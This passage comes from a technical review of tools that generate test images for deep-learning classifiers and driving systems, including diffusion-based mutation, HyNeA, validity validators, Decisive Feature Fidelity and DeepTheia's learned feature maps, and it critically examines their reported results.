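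LATTE encodes a seed image and also an anchor, which is an image from a different class. It moves the seed's code part of the way along the straight line to the anchor's code:

*z*′ = *z*_seed + (*E*/10)(*z*_anchor − *z*_seed),

where *E* is a whole number of steps out of ten. It then replaces *z*′ with the nearest codebook entries and decodes the result. Snapping to the codebook is meant to keep the image plausible, because the decoder never receives an entry it did not learn to decode. Variety comes from using many anchors. An 8 can move towards several different 9s, then towards several 3s, and each anchor gives one test image.

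LATTE can process images in large batches because no image depends on the result for another. On one digit classifier, it took 8.7 seconds per 10,000 images, compared with 11.8 for SINVAD and 38.3 for Mimicry. With equal budgets, LATTE found 2,982 failures, Mimicry 2,451 and SINVAD 322. On a classifier for ImageNet photographs, LATTE found 6,137 failures, Mimicry 5,614 and SINVAD 942. LATTE was again the fastest, taking 54 seconds, compared with 68 for SINVAD and 214 for Mimicry.

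In these counts, a failure is any image that the classifier labels differently from its seed. Duan and colleagues set the limit at *E* = 5 because images beyond it looked more like the anchor than the seed. But an image at *E* = 5 is already halfway to the anchor, and a digit halfway between an 8 and a 9 may well be a 9. They treat the changed labels as signs of instability, not as definite errors. To check how far the images had strayed, they used a separate vision network to compare the embeddings of each seed and its test image. LATTE's images stayed closest to their seeds on average, with a distance of 0.112 on digits, compared with 0.135 for SINVAD and 0.159 for Mimicry. These averages are less than one standard deviation apart, and a small distance between embeddings does not guarantee that a person would still read an 8. The evidence that LATTE is faster is therefore stronger than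 the evidence that it finds more real errors.

### How diffusion models make variations

A diffusion model's training compares the noise *ε* that the algorithm mixed into a clean image with the noise that the network finds in the resulting picture *x*ₜ. The number *t* says how far the noising has gone. Training reduces

‖*ε* − *ε*_θ(*x*ₜ, *t*)‖²,

the squared difference between the real noise and the network's prediction *ε*_θ. To generate an image, the model subtracts part of the predicted noise in each of a set number of sampling steps. More steps usually give a cleaner picture and always take longer.

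Stable Diffusion, the model in most of these tools, denoises the compressed codes of a variational autoencoder and decodes them into an image only at the end, which saves computation. It also feeds a text prompt to the network at every denoising step. A setting called the guidance scale controls how strictly the image follows the prompt.

DeepTheia, the illumination search with learned axes, uses Stable Diffusion to mutate photographs. Zohdinasab and colleagues applied this method to two ImageNet classes, pizza and teddy, but for digits they kept the older method of moving points on the outline. They adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to each class with DreamBooth, a technique that retrains the whole model on pictures of one subject. They trained for 3,000 steps on all the ImageNet training images of the class and 200 pictures that the model itself had generated from a prompt such as "A photo of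 pizza".

To mutate an image, DeepTheia gives the adapted model the image as a reference, together with a fixed prompt containing the class name and a request for high quality. It generates the new image with a procedure called RIVAL. At each denoising step, RIVAL matches the statistics of the new image's code to those of the reference and gives the network access to features of the reference. Adding noise to the reference and removing it again works badly, because a partly noised photograph has different statistics from the pure noise on which generation normally starts. With a pizza as the reference, the output is a different pizza in much the same style. DeepTheia uses a guidance scale of 5 and 50 sampling steps, then scores the new image with the classifier fitness above and places it on the feature map. Each run started from 100 real photographs and lasted three hours.

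Zohdinasab and colleagues write that the prompt guarantees that the image keeps its intended class, but other results suggest that a prompt alone does not. Maryam and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion with class prompts, and when they used large mutation steps, people saw a teddy bear in only 46 of 82 valid failing images that should have shown one. Their mutations alter the model's starting noise and use no reference photograph, so DeepTheia may well do better.

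### Steering diffusion with gradients

Diffusion models are slow, and the generate-and-test loop needs many images. Weissl, Riccio and colleagues (2026) estimate in *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* that Mimicry's search would take about 1,149 seconds per ImageNet test if it used a diffusion model instead of StyleGAN. Their tool, HyNeA, replaces random mutation with calculated changes.

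It builds on ControlNet, which steers a diffusion model by attaching a trainable copy of some of its blocks and leaving the original network unchanged. The copy's output passes through connecting layers whose weights start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first and begins to shift what the original network produces as the weights grow. ControlNet normally has to learn from many pairs of images and control signals, such as a photograph and a sketch of its outlines. For testing, that would mean collecting examples of failures before looking for them.

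HyNeA needs no such examples, because it trains the attached copy afresh for every single test. It generates an image from noise and runs the system under test on it. It then calculates a loss with two parts:

*L* = ‖*X*′ − *X*‖ + CE(*y*′, *t*).

The first part of the loss is the pixel difference between the current image *X*′ and the original *X*, which keeps the two similar. The second part, the cross-entropy, is small when the system's output *y*′ matches a wrong class *t* that the tester chose. Backpropagation, the standard method for training networks, goes backwards through the system under test and then through all the denoising steps to calculate how each weight in the copy affects the loss. HyNeA adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, generates the image again and repeats until the system fails.

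A random search has to try many changes to find a good one, while HyNeA calculates a promising direction each time. HyNeA ran one ImageNet classifier about 25 times per test, compared with about 2,500 times for Mimicry and 700 for the diffusion version of the search by Maryam and colleagues. The difference in time is much smaller because each of HyNeA's rounds is slow. HyNeA averaged 94 seconds per test, compared with 109 for Mimicry and 206 for the diffusion search. It also needs a lot of memory and access to the internals of the system under test.

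Image quality is a stronger argument for HyNeA. Weissl and colleagues showed ImageNet test images to 20 people and asked whether the original object was still there. The answer was yes for 79% of HyNeA's images, 46% of the diffusion search's and 29% of Mimicry's. The diffusion search's figure is based on only four images, because that search covered two of the ten classes. Agreement between the respondents was only fair.

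HyNeA is also the only one of these tools that its developers tried on road scenes. They tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on images from a version of Stable Diffusion adapted to roads, with the layout of each scene taken from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings. HyNeA produced ten test images for each of five kinds of object. It targeted the five most confident detections in each image and changed the class of all of them, while the diffusion search changed 72%. HyNeA needed about 6 runs of the detector and 113 seconds per test, compared with 232 runs and 175 seconds for the diffusion search.

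In the example images, detections disappear while the street looks much the same. But the human study covered only ImageNet, so there is no measure of how often the object was still visible in the driving images. This matters because HyNeA could lower its loss by making the detector miss a visible car or by removing the car from the image, and only the first is a detector error. The penalty on pixel differences discourages removing a large car but does little to discourage removing a small, distant one.

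### Which model for which images?

The tools above differ in both their search methods and their generative models, so their results can't show which kind of model is best. Maryam and colleagues isolated the effect of the model by running the same search loop with each kind. They used MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes teddy bear and pizza, with 100 starting codes for each combination. They tried a small and a large mutation step. On an online platform, 364 people judged the failing images, with two people judging each image. The researchers counted an image as valid only if both people saw something from the right domain in it, such as any digit. They then checked whether the valid images still showed the original class.

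The table gives the results for the large step. Each entry is the number of usable tests (valid images that kept their class) out of all the images the classifier got wrong.

| Images | Variational autoencoder | Adversarial network | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 36 of 99 (36%) | 42 of 96 (44%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 (12%) | 15 of 83 (18%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 (10%) | 5 of 69 (7%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
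| Teddy bear | 9 of 14 (64%) | 23 of 85 (27%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| Pizza | 15 of 25 (60%) | 44 of 99 (44%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

In 11 of the 15 combinations, at least half of the "failures" were useless as tests, so reporting only how often the classifier's answer changed greatly overstates how well a tool works.

For digits and house numbers, the adversarial network produced the most usable tests, followed by the autoencoder. Diffusion did badly because it had been trained on large colour pictures and had to adapt to tiny ones. Maryam and colleagues add that such simple images offer little detail for the denoising to work on. For colour photographs, the order reverses. The autoencoder's images were so poor that the classifier recognised only 14 of 100 starting teddy bears and 25 of 100 starting pizzas, so its seemingly good percentages for these classes come from few starting images. The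 classifier recognised 99 of the adversarial network's 100 starting pizzas, but mutations often turned them into something else.

Part of diffusion's advantage comes from its training rather than its design. Maryam and colleagues trained most of the other models from scratch on each dataset, but they only fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which had already learned from a huge general collection of images. For ImageNet, they fine-tuned it for just the two classes they tested. The comparison is still a fair guide for testers, who would also use the pretrained model.

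Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity or change the class, and their figures support this for most combinations. House numbers made by diffusion are an exception: 15 of 66 failing images were usable with the small step, but only 4 of 95 with the large one. A tester should probably try both step sizes on a new kind of image.

Diffusion generates images much more slowly than an adversarial network. On the benchmark's graphics card, one pizza image took about 1.9 seconds with diffusion and 0.02 seconds with the adversarial network. With 25 images per round and the average number of rounds at the large step, finding one failing pizza image took roughly 10 minutes with diffusion and 25 seconds with the adversarial network. Even after discarding the unusable images, the adversarial network needed about a twelfth of the computing time per usable test. But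 it takes more human time, because someone has to look through 99 images to find the 44 usable ones, and on CIFAR-10, 69 images to find 5. The adversarial network for ImageNet also took 15 days to train, while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion took half an hour.

The benchmark contains no driving images. Camera frames from a car resemble the photographs more than the digits, which favours diffusion. But a street contains many objects whose positions matter, and a prompt as simple as "a photo of pizza" can't specify them. Weissl and colleagues had to supply a map of each road scene, marking which pixels belonged to the road, the cars and so on, to get a sensible layout. Testing a steering network requires even more precise control of the generator, because a small shift of a lane line changes the correct steering angle while the image still looks just as much like a road.

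## Is a generated image still a valid test?

A generated image can be an invalid test because it no longer shows anything from the system's domain. If a tester asks an image editor for a dust storm and gets a frame of solid brown, there is no road to follow, so no steering angle is right or wrong. An image can also be invalid because its correct answer has changed but the tester still uses the old one. Suppose the editor adds autumn trees to a straight road and bends the road to the left in the process. A network that follows the bend steers correctly, but a tester who still expects the old steering angle will record an error.

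Researchers call an edit label-preserving if the original answer remains correct. A changed label is harder to spot than a ruined image, because the new image may look fine on its own.

### What people saw in generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, checked five generators for both problems. DeepXplore and a similar tool, DLFuzz, alter pixels directly. SINVAD and a tool called Feature Perturbations alter the internal values of a generative model, and DeepJanus alters the outline of a digit. The study used handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs, but no driving scenes. Each tool had to produce 100 misclassified images of the digit 5 for each of the two digit collections, and 20 misclassified images of pizza for ImageNet. The study did not run DeepJanus on pizzas because it had no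 suitable outline model for them.

The researchers recruited 220 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that the image did not belong to the domain. "Valid" here means only that both people placed the image in the domain. The table gives the share of images that were valid and, after the slash, the share of valid images that kept their label.

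| Tool | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% / 92% | 77% / 79% | 90% / 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% / 99% | 96% / 50% | 100% / 95% |
| SINVAD | 100% / 58% | 90% / 9% | 60% / 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% / 54% | 81% / 46% | 100% / 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% / 93% | 61% / 9% | – |

Most of the images still showed a digit or a pizza, but many of the fives had turned into other digits. In the clearest case, people accepted 90% of SINVAD's house-number images as house numbers, but only 9% of those still showed a 5.

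Riccio and Tonella suspect that SINVAD does worse than Feature Perturbations because it lets the generative model's internal values leave the range seen in training. DLFuzz makes changes so small that people could nearly always recognise the result, but its images are close copies of their seeds and add little variety to a test set.

The percentages exclude images on which the two people disagreed about validity. This removed about a quarter of the house numbers and half of SINVAD's pizzas, so the 60% in the table is 6 images out of 10.

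### Validators that measure unfamiliarity

Checking every image by hand is slow, so Riccio and Tonella also tried two automatic validators, DAIV and SelfOracle. Both train a variational autoencoder on the same images as the system under test. The autoencoder usually reconstructs unfamiliar images less accurately, and the validator rejects an image if its reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. SelfOracle, originally built for driving systems, sets its threshold from the errors on the training images, so that it would reject only 0.01% of similar ones. DAIV also needs a set of images from outside the domain, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

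The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. Accepting every image would have agreed with people more often, 90% of the time, because the human judges found 819 of the 914 images they agreed on to be valid. SelfOracle rejected only 29 of the 95 invalid images. All 29 were house numbers from DeepJanus, where it rejected 75 of 76 images, including 46 that people could read. On handwritten digits and pizzas, neither validator rejected any of the invalid images.

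An autoencoder can wrongly reject or accept an image because it responds to low-level patterns, while people look for meaning. Faint noise behind a handwritten digit can get the image rejected, even though anyone can still read the digit. ImageNet's photographs are so varied that the autoencoders learned to rebuild almost anything, so they accepted even incoherent patchworks of texture. Street scenes are also full of varied detail, so the same weakness could well appear there. Neither validator checks whether the label has changed.

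### Comparing the road before and after an edit

For a car that only has to stay in its lane, the shape of the road largely determines the right answer, so a validator can check that directly. Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, did this for frames from a driving simulator. They used diffusion models to change the weather, season or place in each frame, and later let driving systems steer by the altered images. Their validator works as follows:

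1. Take a simulator frame and its edited version.
2. Run a segmentation network on both. It labels every pixel as road or background.
3. Compare the two road masks and compute a similarity score, where 1 means that they match perfectly.
4. Keep the edited image if the score is at least 0.9. Otherwise discard it and generate another.

To choose the threshold, they sorted 150 simulator frames by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns, and compared the scores within and between these groups. They settled on a strict value because accepting a wrong road does more harm than rejecting a good one.

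The validator's rejection rate depends on the editing method. It rejected about 48% of the images from instruction-editing, in which a model follows a written command such as "change season to autumn" and may redraw the whole picture. Inpainting keeps the original road pixels and repaints only the surroundings, and the validator rejected less than 1% of its images. A third method inpaints the picture and then refines all of it to blend the parts together, and the validator rejected 12% of its images.

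Baresi and colleagues then showed people 108 pairs of original and edited frames and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction. Half of the pairs had passed the validator and half had failed. At least two-thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People: same road | People: different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

Baresi and colleagues report 3% false positives, or 3 of all 87 pairs. The usual false-positive rate counts only the pairs that people judged to be different, which gives 3 of 23, or 13%. A tester will probably care most about how many of the accepted images are bad, which was 3 of 51, or about 6%. The validator also rejected 16 good images, but these only take time to replace.

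The road check caught 20 of 23 bad images, a much higher share than SelfOracle's 29 of 95, although the two studies used different images and asked people different questions. The road check is also narrower because its mask only separates road from background, so a lane line that moves or vanishes within the road may not affect the score. For city driving, Baresi and colleagues also applied the check to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, and required a score of 0.9 on each.

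Some edits change how the car should drive without changing the shape of anything in the image. A car on snow may need to steer differently because its tyres grip less, even if the road is in the same place. The validator can't detect this, so Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain.

### Asking people about the uncertain cases

In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a firm that looks for defects in photographs of power lines. The firm had altered 847 photographs from South Korea to imitate rain, fog and snow in Canada. Some of the altered images were too white to use. Others looked fine to ordinary viewers, but the edit could still have hidden a defect, so the firm's experts had to check whether, for instance, a cracked insulator still looked cracked.

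The researchers' tool, HiL-TV, learns from such judgements by active learning, in which a program asks people for labels as it goes along:

1. People label some pairs of original and altered images as valid or invalid.
2. The tool describes every pair by 13 numbers, each from a different way of comparing two images. Some compare pixels and others compare embeddings.
3. A small classifier learns to predict validity from the 13 numbers.
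4. The tool accepts every prediction whose confidence is above a chosen threshold.
5. It picks a batch at random from the remaining pairs and asks a person to label them.
6. It retrains the classifier and returns to step 4 until no pairs are left.

On 6,493 power-line pairs, HiL-TV reached 96% accuracy when people labelled 19.5% of the pairs, and 99% when they labelled 43%. On 1,574 altered CIFAR-10 images, people had to label 48.8% and 82.1% to reach the same levels. These accuracies count the human labels as correct, so all the errors fall among the pairs that the classifier labelled. At 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the classifier labelled 17.9% of the pairs and got about one in eighteen of those wrong.

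With equal amounts of human labelling, HiL-TV averaged 97% accuracy and clearly beat two validators that each rely on one measure. The active-learning loop accounted for 7.5 percentage points of its accuracy. Some of that gain probably comes from the test design, because people label the pairs that are difficult for the classifier and the researchers then score it on the easier pairs that remain.

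HiL-TV has no driving results yet, but its method is not specific to power-line images. A driving team would have to supply its own labels, because the useful measures differ between image sets. For example, one comparison of embeddings had a correlation of 0.78 with validity on the power-line images and 0.01 on CIFAR-10.

### Looking real and behaving as if real

An image can pass all these checks and still look artificial. In a second survey by Baresi and colleagues, people rated instruction-edited images as less realistic than inpainted ones. Instruction-editing also produced the most driving failures, which Baresi and colleagues suggest may be partly due to the lack of realism. Zhang and colleagues had raised the same doubt about DeepTest's painted rain.

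The realism of an image is a poor guide to how a network will behave on it. Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, used two image-translation models, pix2pix and CycleGAN, to make simulator frames look like photographs. They tested a vehicle detector, YOLOv3, on 1,064 street scenes from a virtual copy of KITTI, and a DAVE-2 steering network on 197 images of an indoor track for a small model car. Each simulated image had a real counterpart, so they could check whether 13 common image-quality metrics predicted the difference between the network's error on the translated image and its error on the real one.

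None of the metrics that score single images worked consistently. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, for example, rises as the pixels of two images become more alike. A higher ratio went with smaller errors for the steering network on CycleGAN's images (correlations from −0.33 to −0.45), but with larger errors for the vehicle detector on pix2pix's images (0.30 to 0.35). In the detector's case, it would have been a mistake to choose the test images whose pixels were closest to the real ones.

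A metric that compares segmentations did better, but only when restricted to the class that matters for the task, which was vehicles for the detector and road for the steering network. Its correlation with the errors always had the right sign and ranged from 0.15 to 0.57. Baresi and colleagues used this metric for their validator's score, reversing the scale so that higher is better. Even the strongest correlation accounts for only about a third of the variation in error, so the metric is better for filtering images than for predicting what the network will do.

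*Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration* (2024) gives one reason why an image's appearance can mislead testers. It treats the closeness of images and the closeness of the network's outputs as separate properties. The first guarantees the second only if the network is robust, meaning that small changes to an image barely affect its output. Testers can't assume robustness, because a lack of it is one of the things they are looking for.

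### Decisive Feature Fidelity

Matching outputs are not enough to show that a generated image is a valid test either. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) notes that real and synthetic tests can give similar overall estimates while detecting very different failures. Even on a single pair of images, outputs can match for different reasons. *Quantifying Fidelity* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that steers 20 degrees to the left in both a real scene and its synthetic copy, but reacts to a pedestrian in the real scene and to a road sign in the copy.

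Their measure, Decisive Feature Fidelity, compares the parts of the two images that determine the output. For each image, an algorithm searches for the smallest change that would alter the network's output, and marks the pixels it had to change. It repeats the search from several random starts, averages the results into a map and shrinks the map to a grid of 16 by 16 cells. If *M*ᵣ is the map for the real image and *M*ₛ the map for the synthetic one, the distance between them is

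*D* = (1/256) Σ (*M*ᵣ,ₚ − *M*ₛ,ₚ)²,

where *p* runs over the 256 cells. The synthetic image passes if *D* is at most a threshold ε. Safaei and colleagues set ε so that 90% or 95% of an existing set of synthetic images would pass. A pass therefore means that an image is no worse than most of that set, which is weaker than showing that the network uses the same evidence.

They applied the measure to 2,126 pairs of KITTI photographs and virtual copies, using three networks: one that steers, one that finds the drivable area and one that finds lane lines. Agreement in output correlated only weakly with agreement in evidence, with rank correlations between −0.21 and 0.13. The new measure may pick up something that the outputs don't show, or it may be mostly noise, which would correlate weakly with anything.

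In a follow-up experiment in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a copy of the steering network to rely on the wrong evidence. They added a small patch to the top left of driving images and trained the copy to read the angle from the patch's brightness. They trained another copy to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new frames, they set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original network's output. The patch-reading copy's evidence map concentrated on the patch at 3.5 times the level expected by chance, and it was 2.1 times as far from the original network's map as the road-reading copy's map was. So the measure can detect a wrong reason that does not show in the outputs, at least for steering. A similar experiment did not work for the other two networks.

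Other results in the follow-up are less encouraging. When Safaei and colleagues computed the evidence maps by a second method, the two versions of the distance agreed well for the drivable area (rank correlation 0.87) but poorly for steering (0.13) and lane lines (0.11). The choice of method therefore heavily affects which images fail, even for the steering network, on which the planted patch worked so well. In 2025, they used the measure to adjust an image generator and found that its images improved. In 2026, they retrained the generators in a stricter test and found no significant improvement for any of the three networks.

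### Which standard for which image?

Label preservation has to come first, because a wrong expected answer makes a test invalid however realistic the image is and whatever evidence the network uses. People can judge whether the label still holds without a photograph of the same scene, and for lane-keeping the road-mask check covers much of what needs checking.

It is harder to tell whether an error on a valid image would also happen on a real road. Decisive Feature Fidelity addresses this more directly than visual realism does, but so far it is reliable enough only for choosing which images to inspect. Safaei and colleagues recommend a similar use in the follow-up. They treat a large distance as a reason to withhold or inspect an image, but do not accept a small distance as evidence of safety.

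The measure also needs a matching real image, which testers rarely have for the unusual scenes they most want to generate. *Quantifying Fidelity* therefore recommends it mainly for simulators that copy recorded scenes. If a tester deliberately changes the scene, the evidence the network relies on may rightly change too. At night, for example, a network may be right to rely on painted lines in the headlights instead of a dark verge. A sensible compromise would be to have the generator reproduce ordinary scenes first, compare the network's evidence on those with its evidence on the real images, and then check the generator's night and storm images with road masks and human judges.

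## How can a neural network supply the features?

To classify an image, a neural network has to detect shapes, colours and textures, which its inner layers represent as numbers. DeepTheia builds the axes of its feature map from these numbers, so nobody has to name a property or define a metric for it. Other tools take their axes from the codes of an autoencoder. DeepTheia's evaluation used handwritten digits and everyday photographs but no driving images. Two of the autoencoder tools have driving results, one on simulated frames for steering networks and the other on traffic signs.

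### From activations to a grid cell

DeepTheia keeps the MAP-Elites search from DeepHyperion but changes how an image gets its place on the map. Zohdinasab and colleagues compute the place in three steps:

1. Run the image through a network and record the activations of a late layer. This network can be the system under test, in which case a suitable layer is the last one before the output scores. It can also be a general-purpose network. They used VGG16, an image-recognition network from the University of Oxford, and read its last pooling layer.
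2. Reduce this list of activations to two numbers by principal component analysis.
3. Turn each number into a grid coordinate by scaling it and rounding down, as DeepHyperion does.

The principal component analysis happens once, before the search, on the training images of a single class, and keeps the two directions in which their activations vary most. If *a* is an image's list of activations, *ā* the average list and *u*ᵢ one of the two directions, the image's coordinate on axis *i* is

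*x*ᵢ = ⌊*α*ᵢ*l*ᵢ⌋, with *l*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ · (*a* − *ā*).

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. In an invented example, a layer has four neurons with average activations (3, 2, 1, 2), the directions are *u*₁ = (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) and *u*₂ = (0, 0, 0.6, 0.8), and the scaling factor is 2.5 on both axes. Image A has activations (5, 1, 2, 4), which differ from the average by (2, −1, 1, 2). So *l*₁ = 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.0 and *l*₂ = 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. Scaling gives 2.5 and 5.5, and rounding down puts the image in cell (2, 5).

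| Image | Activations | Difference from average | *l*₁ | *l*₂ | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 1, 2, 4) | (2, −1, 1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.2 | (2, 5) |
| B | (7, 1, 2, 4) | (4, −1, 1, 2) | 2.6 | 2.2 | (6, 5) |
| C | (2, 5, 2, 4) | (−1, 3, 1, 2) | 1.0 | 2.2 | (2, 5) |

Image C falls in the same cell as A even though their first two activations are far apart, because their activations differ only in a direction that the analysis discarded. The analysis discards far more with a real network. VGG16's last pooling layer has 25,088 activations for a 224 by 224 pixel image, which the analysis reduces to two numbers. Zohdinasab and colleagues do not report how much of the variation those two numbers retain.

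The analysis also does not use information about which images the system gets wrong. It finds the main ways in which, say, pictures of pizza differ from each other, but the failures may depend on something else. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the resulting map separates failures from correct answers.

### Average cell impurity

A useful map would have cells in which the system nearly always fails and cells in which it nearly always succeeds. Zohdinasab and colleagues measure this with average cell impurity. If *p*_fail is the share of images in a cell that the system gets wrong and *p*_correct is the share it gets right, the cell's impurity is

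1 − (*p*_fail² + *p*_correct²).

A cell with 8 failures among 10 images scores 1 − (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.32. This is the chance that two images drawn at random from the cell, with replacement, have different outcomes. The score is 0 when all the images in a cell have the same outcome and 0.5 when they split evenly. The map's score is the average over all filled cells.

A cell with a single image always scores 0, because the score measures disagreement between images in the same cell. About 40% of the filled cells on the ImageNet maps held only one image, and they lower the average without giving the tester any information. Excluding them would raise an average of 0.047 to 0.047/0.6, or about 0.078. The share was similar for both networks that supplied features, so single-image cells hardly distort the comparison between those networks, but they make all the maps look purer than they are. A finer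 grid would lower the score further, because more images would be alone in their cells.

The score also depends on how often the system fails. If a network gets 1% of images wrong and the errors fall at random, a well-filled cell scores about 0.02. At an error rate of 12%, it scores 0.21. A low average can therefore mean that the map sorts failures well or that the system rarely fails.

### Learned and hand-made axes on digits

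For handwritten digits, Zohdinasab and colleagues compared DeepTheia with DeepHyperion-CS. Both tools altered images of the digit 5 by moving points on its outline and used a grid of 25 by 25 cells. Each tool ran ten times for an hour. The table also gives results for the ordinary MNIST test images, sorted along the same axes without any search.

| Axes | Test images: filled cells | Test images: impurity | Generated images: filled cells | Generated images: impurity |
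|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves and luminosity | 93 | 0.006 | 269.2 | 0.070 |
| Orientation and luminosity | 217 | 0.007 | 288.6 | 0.031 |
| Orientation and moves | 88 | 0.005 | 279.2 | 0.083 |
| Learned, strong classifier | 225 | 0.004 | 262.5 | 0.028 |
| Learned, weak classifier | 278 | 0.196 | 357.1 | 0.169 |
| Learned, VGG16 | 272 | 0.008 | 346.3 | 0.052 |

The strong classifier, which labels 99.11% of test digits correctly, supplied the axes with the lowest impurity. Their impurity was 0.028, only slightly below the 0.031 of the best hand-made pair, and they filled slightly fewer cells than any hand-made pair. The result may also be partly circular. The classifier's last layer before the output is one step from its answer, so fives that it mislabels as sixes are likely to have similar activations there, an advantage the hand-made axes don't have.

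VGG16 filled many more cells of its map than the hand-made axes, orientation and luminosity, but the hand-made pair sorted failures better on the reported averages. The gap between the average impurities, 0.052 and 0.031, is at least three times the spread between runs, which was 0.007 for VGG16 and 0.005 for the hand-made pair. This makes it hard to accept Zohdinasab and colleagues' description of the impurities as comparable, which they base on a statistical test that found no significant difference. VGG16's result is still good for axes that required no human labelling and came from a network not built for digits.

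The weak classifier filled the most cells and had by far the highest impurity. Zohdinasab and colleagues had trained it with a learning rate a thousand times too low, which reduced its accuracy to 88.12%. They explain that a poor network has not learned to give similar digits similar activations. Similar fives therefore scatter over many cells, and each cell contains both failures and successes. This is why the number of filled cells alone is a bad measure of a map.

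The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of poor features, because the weak classifier must also have been the system under test in that row. The strong classifier makes 89 errors on MNIST's 10,000 test images. Even if each error fell in a separate cell with exactly one correctly read image, the average impurity over 278 cells would be 0.16, below the 0.196 in the table. Part of the weak classifier's impurity therefore comes from its many errors and not from its poor features. To separate the two effects, a tester would have to sort the strong classifier's failures with the weak classifier's features.

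### Photographs of pizzas and teddy bears

ImageNet has no hand-made map to compare with. The system under test was ResNet50, a widely used classifier. DeepTheia generated new images with its diffusion-based mutator.

| Class | Axes from | Training images: filled cells | Training images: impurity | Generated images: filled cells | Generated images: impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | ResNet50 | 276 | 0.048 | 146.4 | 0.021 |
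| Pizza | VGG16 | 272 | 0.039 | 185.4 | 0.011 |
| Teddy | ResNet50 | 229 | 0.100 | 163.9 | 0.061 |
| Teddy | VGG16 | 251 | 0.052 | 159.2 | 0.047 |

VGG16 sorted ResNet50's failures better than ResNet50's own activations did, for both classes. A tester can therefore build a map without access to the inside of the system, and can do so early in development, when the system's own features are still poor. The result comes from a single outside network, though, and Zohdinasab and colleagues leave newer ones for future work.

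The generated images filled fewer cells than the training images, probably because there were fewer generated images. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, while each run started from 100 photographs and used diffusion, which generates images slowly.

Zohdinasab and colleagues summarize their results as an impurity below 0.04 with more than 200 filled cells, and the same sentence appears in Zohdinasab's earlier thesis. Of the seven maps of generated images, only the digit map with axes from the strong classifier meets both conditions. None of the four ImageNet maps has 200 filled cells, and both teddy maps also have an impurity of 0.04 or more. The summary may be based on averages, since the six maps that remain without the weak classifier have a mean impurity of 0.037 and a mean of 211 filled cells.

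### Retraining on the failures

The failing images can also serve as training data. Zohdinasab and colleagues split the failures from each run in half, trained the classifier further with one half and tested it on the other. For digits, they added the generated images to the original training set. For ImageNet, they used the pizza class and added an equal number of photographs from each of the other 999 classes, so that the classifier would not lose accuracy on them.

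| System | Axes from | Held-out failures: before | Held-out failures: after | Ordinary images: before | Ordinary images: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Strong classifier | 0% | 99.59% | 99.25% | 99.27% |
| Digit classifier | VGG16 | 0% | 99.96% | 99.25% | 99.27% |
| ResNet50 | ResNet50 | 0% | 51.16% | 79.17% | 76.73% |
| ResNet50 | VGG16 | 0% | 63.33% | 79.22% | 76.58% |

The accuracies before retraining are 0% because the test half contains only failures. The near-perfect repair of the digit classifier is less impressive than it looks, because both halves come from one search and can contain mutants of the same original five. The classifier may therefore already have trained on an image very similar to the one it is tested on. On ImageNet, the repair varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations of 17 and 28 percentage points.

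ResNet50 also lost about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs, or 25 more errors in every thousand. Zohdinasab and colleagues see no significant drop, but the loss hardly varied between repetitions. The retraining procedure probably caused it, rather than DeepTheia's images. As a baseline, Zohdinasab and colleagues generated ten images with an unadapted Stable Diffusion, using prompts such as "A photo of pizza", and retrained the classifier on those with the same settings. Ordinary accuracy fell from 79.19% to 76.68%, almost exactly as it had with DeepTheia's images.

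The classifier's accuracy on the baseline's plain diffusion images is reported as 0.58 before retraining and 0.66 after. These numbers appear alongside figures that are clearly percentages, but they make more sense as fractions, meaning that accuracy rose from 58% to 66%. If 0.58 were a percentage, ResNet50 would have misclassified more than 99% of these pizzas, yet Zohdinasab and colleagues explain the small gain by saying that plain prompts produce typical pizzas that are easy to classify. The reported spread of 0.16 is also too small for percentages. On ten images or fewer, one correct answer changes the accuracy by at least ten points, so results that average 0.58% would vary much more.

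On either reading, the comparison does not show that DeepTheia's images are better training data. Each retrained classifier was tested on images from the generator that supplied its training images, and only DeepTheia's test images were all failures before retraining. A fairer comparison would retrain the baseline classifier on failing pizza images from a search without a feature map, then test both classifiers on the same held-out failures.

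### Measuring coverage with an autoencoder

DeepTheia can place any image on its map, but it cannot directly generate an image for an empty cell, so it has to mutate images and check which cells the results fall in. An autoencoder can both convert an image into features and generate an image from features. It also learns without class labels, so its features do not depend on one particular task.

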